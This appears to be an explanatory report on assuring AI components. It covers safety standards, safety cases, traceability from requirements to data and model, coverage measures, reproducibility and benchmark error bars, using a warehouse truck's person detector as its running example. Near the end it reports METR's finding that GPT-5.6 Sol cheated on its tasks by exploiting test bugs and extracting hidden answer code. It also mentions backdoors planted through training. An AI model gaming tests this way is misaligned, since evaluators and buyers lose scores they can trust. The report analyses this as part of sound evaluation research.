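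ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. Among other things, it adds a model of how errors arise in learned parts, a method for deriving their safety requirements, and a life cycle for datasets. It also provides for re-evaluating the safety argument periodically once vehicles are on the road. It doesn't cover hazard analysis, which remains part of the work on the whole vehicle. ISO acknowledges that it can't give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Each project therefore has to make its own safety argument.

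UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is a standard from the American safety organisation UL for vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL also had mining, agriculture and maintenance in mind, so this standard is the closest fit for the truck. It centres on a safety case and has long lists of topics for developers to consider. Koopman and Widen point to two differences from the ISO approach. UL 4600 counts damage to property and the environment as losses, as well as injury to people, and it requires developers to consider the vehicle's total risk. Total risk matters because ten hazards could each be just tolerable and still add up to an unacceptable risk.

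According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 covers the validation of machine-learning functions but sets no level of acceptable risk and no pass mark. UL describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. The developer defines what "safe" means in its own case, so an assessor needs to examine that definition first.

These standards are still changing. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both in their first editions. In October 2025, ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision, and it has registered a project for a second edition. In February 2026, it marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. UL 4600 reached its third edition in March 2023. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) announced that edition's new examples for driverless lorries.

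### Confirmation bias

The best-known critic of safety cases is the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She examined their use in regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and later summarised her objections in a mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She argued that people who try to show that a system is safe tend to favour evidence that it is, and that reviewers have the same bias. She considered most of the published safety cases she had seen incorrect. She also doubted that regulators could have the expertise to judge every argument individually, and preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

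The standard example of a bad safety case comes from the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. In his official review, quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors, missed the key dangers, and was in his view virtually worthless as a safety tool. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* goes further, saying the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave also said that safety cases should be about managing risk, not assuming safety, which suggests he wanted to improve them rather than abolish them.

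Confirmation bias could be an even bigger problem for learned systems. A team with a dozen test sets, several metrics and a new model every week has many chances to find a favourable result. A sceptical reviewer also has no readable program to use to contradict it.

Prescriptive rules don't avoid the problem entirely. A contributor to the same thread, who described a three-year rail project with 50 people, agreed with Leveson about the bias but thought it affected every regulatory framework. He had found the safety case a clean way of communicating with the rail authority. In a review of Leveson's paper, Wilkinson adds that real regimes often combine prescriptive rules with broader goals. Lord Cullen recommended this combination after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988. Regulators also have much less past experience on which to base rules for learned parts. They could write detailed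 rules for the truck's brakes but would struggle to do so for the contents of the training set.

Another response is to make the doubts part of the safety case. A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. Under the truck's Goal 3, someone might write, "Everyone in the test encounters was standing." The team then has to test with people who crouch or kneel, narrow the claim, or leave the defeater in place for the owner to see. If the new tests show that the detector misses crouching people, the goal fails and the truck needs another safeguard.

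In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, a strong safety case should be indefeasible, which roughly means that no realistic new information would overturn its conclusion. It should also rest on established theories, and people should actively argue against it. This standard is hard to meet for a learned detector, because engineers have a good theory of how speed affects stopping distance but a much weaker one of how a network will respond to images unlike any in its tests.

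Which defeaters are listed still depends on who writes them. A team that forgot about crouching when it designed the tests will probably forget it again when it lists defeaters. The method is more convincing if someone who gains nothing from a favourable result writes the list.

A safety case can also become wrong after it is approved. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, costly and error-prone. They built a tool that regenerates parts of a GSN argument when certain verification results change, and demonstrated it on a nuclear inspection robot scenario. In their wider proposal, monitors would reopen a goal if an assumption failed in operation or if confidence fell below a threshold. For the truck, this might mean reopening Goal 2 when path conflicts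 rise above 100 a year. So far they have implemented only the design stage, and engineers must still link some results by hand.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, found almost no serious research on whether the effort spent on safety cases would be better spent on something else. The main study they identified, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on existing literature and on interviews in which people reported on their own practice. Habli and colleagues dismiss published accounts of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

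In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) says that major accidents stopped recurring in the North Sea oil industry after safety cases were introduced. This is encouraging, but it's a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Cullen's reforms introduced prescriptive rules as well as safety cases, so even if the reforms stopped the accidents, the comparison can't show how much safety cases contributed.

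Better studies would be difficult to run because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few managers would pay to assure the same system twice by different methods. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities also lack this kind of evidence, so the useful question is whether safety cases do better than alternatives such as strict industry-specific standards. They also want researchers to observe how engineers work. Writing a safety case by hand may help because it forces engineers to understand their system. If so, a tool that writes the argument for them could remove much of the benefit.

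## Traceability: linking requirements, data, model and tests

The truck's safety case cites test results, which count as evidence only if the tested detector is the one installed on the trucks. Traceability is the ability to follow links from each hazard and requirement to the relevant data, model version, tests and operating records, and back again. Its strictest form comes from aviation.

### Two-way tracing in aircraft software

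DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. It grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write code and tests. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain that all of these must be linked in both directions, so that every requirement leads to code and tests and all code leads back to a requirement. The backward links help catch code that no requirement calls for, which tests written from the requirements may never run.

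Engineers look for such code by measuring structural coverage. They run the tests they wrote from the requirements and record which parts of the program ran. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives four explanations for a part that didn't run: a requirement is missing, a test is missing, the code is dead and should be removed, or the code is deliberately inactive in this version. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) warn against covering the missed code with a test written from the code itself instead of going back to the requirements, because people who write such a test tend to take whatever the code does as the right answer.

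The standard has three measures of coverage. Suppose the truck's brake controller applies the brakes if the camera signals a person *or* someone presses a stop button.

- *Statement coverage* (Levels A to C) requires every statement to run at least once. A single test with the camera signal on makes the braking statement run.
- *Decision coverage* (Levels A and B) also requires the "if" to come out both true and false. The engineers add a test with no signal and no button. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the button.
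- *Modified condition/decision coverage* (Level A) requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This adds a test with only the button pressed, which exposes the mistake.

The last measure needs at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report single expressions with 36 or more conditions in airborne software. At 100 tests per second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years. Hayhurst and colleagues were writing about the previous edition of the standard, but Chen lists the same three measures for DO-178C.

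### Where the trace stops

The traceability chain for the truck's detector starts normally, with a hazard that leads to the requirement to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. The next link is a file of weights. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map those weights to the functions they implement, so the tracing objectives for low-level requirements cannot be met.

Structural coverage has the opposite problem. It is too easy to achieve when the code does much the same arithmetic for every image. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input exercised 100% of a network's code.

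*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives two explanations for the traceability problem. The more convincing one is that the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. The other is non-deterministic behaviour, since DO-178C assumes that the same input always produces the same output. That is a difficulty for chatbots that choose words at random, but it doesn't explain why nobody can trace the weights of the truck's detector, which doesn't choose at random.

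Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to satisfy DO-178C at Level D, the lowest level that has any objectives, without explaining the network's weights. They train the network before the software process begins, then give it to the programmers as if it were a set of low-level requirements, for which the standard has no objectives at Level D. This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it only helps where failures have minor effects.

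*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) reviews the objectives for Level C, one level up, and finds the gaps there again. It finds no practical way to identify the requirements that emerged in training, and no relevant measure of how well tests cover them. It also notes that EASA's guidance on machine learning has no corresponding objectives, which suggests that the regulator has set these objectives aside for neural networks.

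### Neuron coverage

Researchers tried to restore structural coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is a unit of the network that computes one number from its inputs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold during the tests. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the measure and argued that it was much better than code coverage. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons, so the measure at least differs between networks.

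Researchers soon found problems with neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% coverage, and reports finding faulty behaviour even beyond full coverage. Scores also depend heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues give a six-neuron example in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), where coverage drops from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

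Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether raising coverage makes a set of tests better. They modified two standard methods for altering images so that a network gets them wrong, adding a term that pushed the altered images to activate more neurons. They applied the modified methods to eight networks for recognizing digits or everyday objects or for steering a car, and generated 2,095 sets of tests with over 200,000 images. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the errors found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 results.

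This is strong but not conclusive evidence against using neuron coverage as a target. The "defects" were successful attacks with altered images rather than cases like workers kneeling in an aisle. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and don't claim the measure is useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) may explain the earlier, more favourable results. Its preliminary experiments indicate that the errors researchers had credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for attacks.

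Newer measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined Neural Coverage, a leading one based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls even though the team has tested more. The inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42% from order alone. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

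Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that code coverage isn't a proven guide to defects either. But in aviation it is also used to find code that doesn't trace to any requirement. Neuron coverage can't do this, because individual neurons don't trace to requirements. Whether a neuron is active therefore doesn't show whether a requirement is missing or whether anyone intended what the neuron does.

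### Requirements on data

If a model's weights can't be traced to requirements, engineers can at least trace the data used to train it. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, suggest treating data as instances of the requirements. An image of a kneeling worker labelled "person" is then a small requirement that the detector should identify that worker as a person. The data should therefore have the same properties that engineers want requirements to have.

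To check coverage, the team lists the parameters of the operational domain, such as lighting, distance and posture, and confirms that the data include the full range of each. Agogino and colleagues also describe a two-way check, in which every requirement must refer to at least one parameter and every parameter must appear in at least one requirement. This check restores a little of what DO-178C provides, but it assumes that the list is complete, and it would still pass if nobody had thought to include posture.

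The team needs separate evidence for the labels, showing that the marked part of an image contains a person. Balance is harder to handle, because a balanced dataset may not be representative. At the earlier rate of 1 crouching person in 2,000 encounters, a representative set of 20,000 encounters contains about 10 crouching people, which is probably too few to learn from. The team should add more examples of crouching people for training, even though this distorts the proportions. When it estimates the overall miss rate, it has to restore the real proportions or correct for the difference.

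### Following one missed person back

Suppose a worker is kneeling in an aisle to cut the wrap off a pallet when a truck comes round the corner. The detector gives no signal, but the laser stop brakes the truck and nobody is hurt. An investigator then traces the detector's failure back through the records.

1. *Operating log.* The log contains a laser stop with no person signal before it. A log of detections alone would have contained nothing at all. From the stored images, speed and brake commands, the investigator can establish what happened and that the truck was inside its operational domain, but not why the detector failed.
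2. *Model identifier.* The log entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file of weights. It matches the hash in the test report, so the laboratory almost certainly tested the same file. If the supplier had compressed the weights to fit the truck's computer, the investigator would need a second hash and a record of the conversion. The hash reveals nothing about how the supplier produced the weights, and retraining can't confirm it because two runs normally give different weights.
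3. *Test record.* This gives the version of the test set, the harness, the signal threshold and the outcome of every encounter. Four of the 3,000 encounters involved someone kneeling, and the detector caught all four. The record establishes that the test was real but said little about kneeling. A detector that misses 3 in 10 kneeling people would still catch four out of four about 24% of the time.
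4. *Training configuration.* The supplier kept the code version, settings and starting weights, along with its reason for choosing this model over another candidate. The rejected candidate also misses the worker in the stored images, which suggests that the choice between them wasn't the problem.
5. *Dataset version and lineage.* A snapshot fixes exactly which images the training run used, and the lineage record shows how the team produced them. A cleaning script had deleted every marked person less than 80 pixels tall as a probable labelling mistake. It removed 900 of the 1,100 kneeling people. The investigator can establish this only because the supplier kept the earlier snapshot too.
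6. *Labels and data requirements.* The annotators had marked the kneeling people correctly. The data requirements set minimum numbers for lighting and distance but none for posture, so no check failed when the script deleted them.
7. *Requirement and hazard.* The hazard list includes a truck moving towards a person in its path, and the requirement covers everyone on foot. The chain therefore broke between the requirement and the data.

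Many organisations couldn't complete this exercise. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) proposes that software tag every response with the versions of the model, settings and other parts that produced it, but finds that mainstream software for running models doesn't do this. The paper also proposes including decisions in the lineage, such as the threshold for releasing a model, because a changed threshold can put a different model into service without any change to the training. Tracing is even harder for customers who use a model over the internet, because they usually can't compute a hash of its weights and the provider may replace the model without telling them.

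The links should also work forwards. Once the supplier knows about the faulty script, it needs to find every other detector trained on the same snapshot. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate this, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

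A machine-readable bill of materials, which is a structured inventory of what a product contains, helps with part of the problem. Common formats such as SPDX and CycloneDX now have fields for models and datasets. If someone finds a flaw in a software library, the supplier can search the inventories to see which trucks have it. Doing this by hand is impractical. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects depended, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages. But they note that the proposed inventories for AI describe individual items without connecting them across organisations. An entry such as "warehouse images, version 12" wouldn't show that a script had removed the kneeling workers.

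### Tracing inside the model

The investigator has good reason to suspect that the deleted images caused the miss, but no proof. The most direct check is to restore the images, retrain several times, and test the resulting models on a few hundred new encounters with kneeling people. If the misses fall sharply, the explanation is probably right for models trained in this way, although it still doesn't identify anything in the original weights that produced the miss.

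Training-data attribution is an attempt to answer the question without so much retraining. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. By definition, the contribution of one image is the difference that leaving it out would make, but with 200,000 images this would take 200,000 training runs, and more to average out the randomness of training. A common shortcut, the influence function, estimates the change in the error on a test image as

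(1/*n*) · *g*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(train)

where *n* is the number of training images. Each *g* lists how the error on one image changes as each weight changes, and *H* describes how the average training error curves around the final weights. Roughly, a training image gets a high score if learning from it moved the weights in a direction that also mattered for the test image.

For the missed worker, the top of the ranking might contain useful leads, such as pictures of wrapped pallets of a similar shape or kneeling people whom an annotator failed to mark. But the formula assumes that training ended at a well-defined minimum of the error, which is often untrue of large networks, and that removing an image changes the weights only slightly. Each of 400 similar pictures may also get a score near zero because the others make it redundant, even though removing all 400 would make the detector much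 worse. And in this case the cause is that images are missing from the training set. The method could score the deleted images as possible additions, but only if the supplier still has them and thinks to look.

Interpretability researchers look for meaning in a network's internal activity. Agogino and colleagues describe how this work might link requirements to the network. Researchers first find a pattern of neuron values that corresponds to a concept such as "a person is kneeling". They then replace the words in the requirement with this pattern, so that "if a person is kneeling, signal" becomes a condition on numbers, which a verification tool can check. Agogino and colleagues also describe extracting rules from a network and measuring how well tests cover them, which would be more meaningful than measuring how well tests cover neurons.

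This is the closest thing to the missing link in DO-178C, but Agogino and colleagues say only that such features can "potentially" serve as one. Someone has to show that the pattern represents kneeling, and the evidence for that comes from examples. If the pattern fails to appear for workers half hidden by a pallet, the tool could prove the rewritten requirement even though the truck fails to detect them. Formal verification is also difficult for large networks. For now, attribution and interpretability are better for finding possible causes than for certifying that a requirement is met.

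### VNVSPEC

Engineers often maintain the links outside the model by hand, and these links decay. Arief, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, present VNVSPEC, an open-source framework that stores the links as data and updates the results whenever the tests run. One of their examples is a service that diagnoses medical images:

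1. The user's requirement is that the service shall not return a diagnosis when the quality of the image is outside the operational domain.
2. An engineer derives a narrower requirement with a metric. The service shall reject images with a blur score above 0.35, and the criterion is that it rejects 100% of a set of blurred images.
3. A programmer writes an ordinary test and attaches the requirement's identifier to it.
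4. The framework records the result as a pass, a fail or inconclusive, and carries it up the links to a verdict on the user's requirement.

The "inconclusive" verdict is probably the most valuable part. Under the default rules, a requirement is inconclusive if it calls for a test but has none, or if it has any inconclusive evidence and no failures. An unsuccessful attempt at a mathematical proof is also inconclusive, since the method may be too crude. Only an actual violation justifies a fail. For the truck, 1,000 encounters without a miss ought to be inconclusive, but the framework can't detect this unless the engineers write the necessary sample size into the criterion.

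Arief and colleagues applied VNVSPEC to itself, with 36 requirements and 449 tests, and it caught some real faults during development. They also planted defects in the 36 requirements to test its wording checker. The checker caught all 36 escape clauses such as "where possible" and all 36 missing criteria, but only 17 of 36 vague terms and none of the 36 extra conditions packed into a sentence. They acknowledge that they did all the evaluation of their own framework themselves, and that it doesn't show whether VNVSPEC finds more defects than ordinary practice.

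The blur test has a deeper limit, because a service that rejected every image, sharp or blurred, would pass it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes whether a checker correctly applies a formal criterion from whether the criterion captures the original requirement. VNVSPEC can automate much of the first check, but the second still needs someone who understands what the requirement is for.

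### Logging and documentation duties in the EU

VNVSPEC can also produce a skeleton of the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for "high-risk" systems. These include certain uses in areas such as hiring and some safety components of regulated products. Providers must prepare the documentation before they put a system on the market, keep it up to date, and retain it for ten years. It must cover the system's design, where the training data came from, how they were labelled and cleaned, and the test procedures, and include signed and dated test reports.

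High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor operation. Providers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties have not started yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Separate documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025.

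The Act would give an investigator several of the records in the truck example, but a supplier could comply and still be unable to explain the miss. The logging duty doesn't specifically require camera images, and storing them raises privacy problems in a workplace. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If a pattern of missed kneeling workers only becomes clear after a year, the records of the earliest cases may already have been deleted.

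## Reproducibility: getting the same model and the same result again

Good records let the warehouse owner find out how a laboratory tested the detector. Reproducibility lets the owner check the result by getting it again, exactly or within a stated statistical margin. People use the word for at least four different goals, and a team can reach one of them without the others:

- *The same output from the same model.* An investigator feeds the stored images back into the detector, which again fails to signal.
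- *The same weights from the same recipe.* The supplier trains the detector again and gets an identical file.
- *The same score from the same test.* A second laboratory repeats the test and counts about as many misses.
- *The same conclusion from a new team or new data.* Someone else tests the detector in another warehouse, with other images, and also finds it good enough.

### The same output

A trained network only does arithmetic, but the same weights and input often give different outputs because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but networks add far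 more numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a short program that shuffles and adds eight numbers that should sum to zero. It gets 102 different totals, depending on the order.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that when language models answer questions, the order of additions changes mainly because of batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. To keep all of a graphics chip's cores busy, the software splits its sums differently for small and large batches. Each customer's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which the customer can't see or control. The lab rejects the usual explanation, that the order depends on which of the chip's many cores finishes first, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets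 results identical to the last bit.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly they choose each one. At temperature zero, a model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. In one experiment, researchers gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice.

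To fix this, the researchers rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that the software adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slows processing because the chip can no longer use the fastest way of splitting the work. In a trial with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better version of one operation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models, adopted the method with an average slowdown of about 34%. SGLang also lets users set a seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, for each request, which makes answers repeatable even at temperatures above zero.

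The fix works for people who run a model themselves, but customers of a hosted model can't install it. Even with the fix, a different chip or software version may still change the result. The truck's results are less likely to vary because its detector handles one image at a time on its own computer. But if the laboratory ran its test images in batches of 64 on a faster chip, a few borderline signals could differ from those on the truck.

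Customers of hosted models also have to deal with silent updates. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 case in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no public changelog and could not go back to the earlier version. A customer can restore its own old prompts and filters but not the provider's old model, so it may end up running an untested combination.

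### The same weights

Training involves many random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Engineers can repeat these choices by fixing the random seed, but small rounding differences can still build up over millions of steps. Some of this variation comes from a preference for speed, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate a little when they call training "inherently non-reproducible". Thinking Machines Lab mentions a version of one common training operation that avoids the variation but needs 40% more arithmetic. The supplier of a small detector might accept the extra computation, but hardly anyone could afford to repeat the whole training run for the largest models just to compare the files.

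Differences in weights between two training runs matter mainly if the networks also behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show that they may, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently elsewhere, and nothing in the process favors the right one.

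One of their examples is a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both a *β* of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 days and a *β* of 0.4 with a *D* of 5 days. In the first case, about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and in the second about 15%. The early data fit both cases equally well, so the forecast depends on where the fitting program happened to start.

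D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on these. Most of the drop affected every copy, so underspecification explains only the spread between them. With changes in brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Although the copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, two copies typically gave different answers for 16% of them.

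The same thing happened with models intended for hospitals. Ten eye-disease models, identical except for random starting values in the last stage of training, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The unfamiliar set had 287 images and the standard test had 3,712, but a statistical check suggested that the difference in size didn't explain the greater variation.

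Suppose the truck's supplier trains its detector five times with different seeds and tests each version twice. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Detector | Misses in 10,000 ordinary encounters | Misses in 200 encounters with people kneeling in dim light |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 41 |
| D | 4 | 12 |
| E | 3 | 7 |

All five meet the requirement of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A supplier that ran only the ordinary test might choose C, although a difference between two and four misses could easily be due to chance. Chance could also explain most of the variation among A, B, D and E on the kneeling test, but it can't explain C's 41 misses. The ordinary test doesn't reveal this problem with C because it contains so few kneeling people.

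Test results for A are therefore not evidence about C, even though the same recipe produced both. The supplier has to repeat the stress tests (tests on deliberately difficult inputs) whenever it retrains the detector. The spread also shows that the training data don't determine how a detector will treat kneeling people. Adding images of them is better than retraining until a detector performs well, because the next retraining could produce another detector like C.

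### Attesting to the training process

In conventional software, an outsider can compile the published source code and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the file the supplier distributes. If the build is reproducible, a different hash reveals tampering. This doesn't work for most trained models, because rerunning the training would give a different hash even without tampering.

The alternative is attestation, a signed record of the code, data and settings used in a training run and of the file it produced. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this means trusting whoever signs the record instead of trusting the file. An attacker who controls the training computers can plant a backdoor and still obtain a valid signature. In a similar attack on ordinary software in early 2026, attackers broke into the release process of LiteLLM, a package used in AI products, and published a version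 that stole passwords and keys.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest three ways to reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust. The most practical is to divide the process into steps. Data cleaning and the conversion of the finished weights can be made exactly repeatable, so an outsider can rerun them and compare hashes. Only the training run then needs an attestation. For the truck, outsiders could rerun the cleaning script and the compression of the weights for the onboard computer.

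Another option is to retrain the model several times and check whether the supplier's version falls within the normal range. This could expose a careless substitution, but probably not a hidden backdoor like the one triggered by a sticker. Underspecification also makes the normal range hard to define. Detector C, for example, looks suspicious even though it came from an honest run.

The third option is to use secure hardware in the computer to attest to the run, which makes the record harder to forge. Cesarano and Monperrus consider both retraining and secure hardware promising, but neither yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs. An attestation also establishes only what the supplier did, so the script that deleted the kneeling workers would still have received a valid one.

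### The same score

A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another.

Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% under Standard and 98.6% under Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. With reasoning set to "none", the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%.

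OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

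Astra's two scores measure different things, and neither is more correct. The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what the model can do with its maker's own tools. A buyer should look at the harness closer to the intended product. Comparing scores across harnesses is a common mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and admits that the site had published this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

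Scoring rules can matter even more. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR analysed the results in three ways:

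- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This leaves no data at all for several of the most informative long tasks.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, well beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable.

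METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Its standard rule makes sense for a buyer who wants the task done as instructed, but it may underestimate the ability of a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. A confidence interval covers chance variation under one set of rules, not the effect of changing those rules, so the first analysis could have an upper limit of 40 hours even though another rule would produce more than 270.

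### Error bars on a score

Even with a fixed harness, a score is only an estimate, because different questions would have given a different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

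For a model that gets 320 of 400 questions right, *p* is 0.8 and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 76% to 84%.

Suppose a second model scores 83% on the same questions. If the analyst treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 2.7 points, so the interval runs from −2.4 to +8.4. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because the same questions are usually hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points and the interval narrows to −0.8 to +6.8. The second model may be better, but 400 questions aren't enough to show it.

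The simple formula underestimates the standard error when questions are related. For example, the 2,500 questions in one mathematics benchmark are 250 problems translated into several languages. After allowing for this, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.62 points for a real model, compared with 0.86 using the simple formula. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the simple formula's result.

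The formula also fails for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions should not use error bars based on the central limit theorem, the result behind this formula. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. But a model that is right only 86% of the time would still get all 20 right about once in 20 attempts. For rare failures, even a few thousand cases can be too few, which is why the earlier calculation for the truck's detector used exact probabilities.

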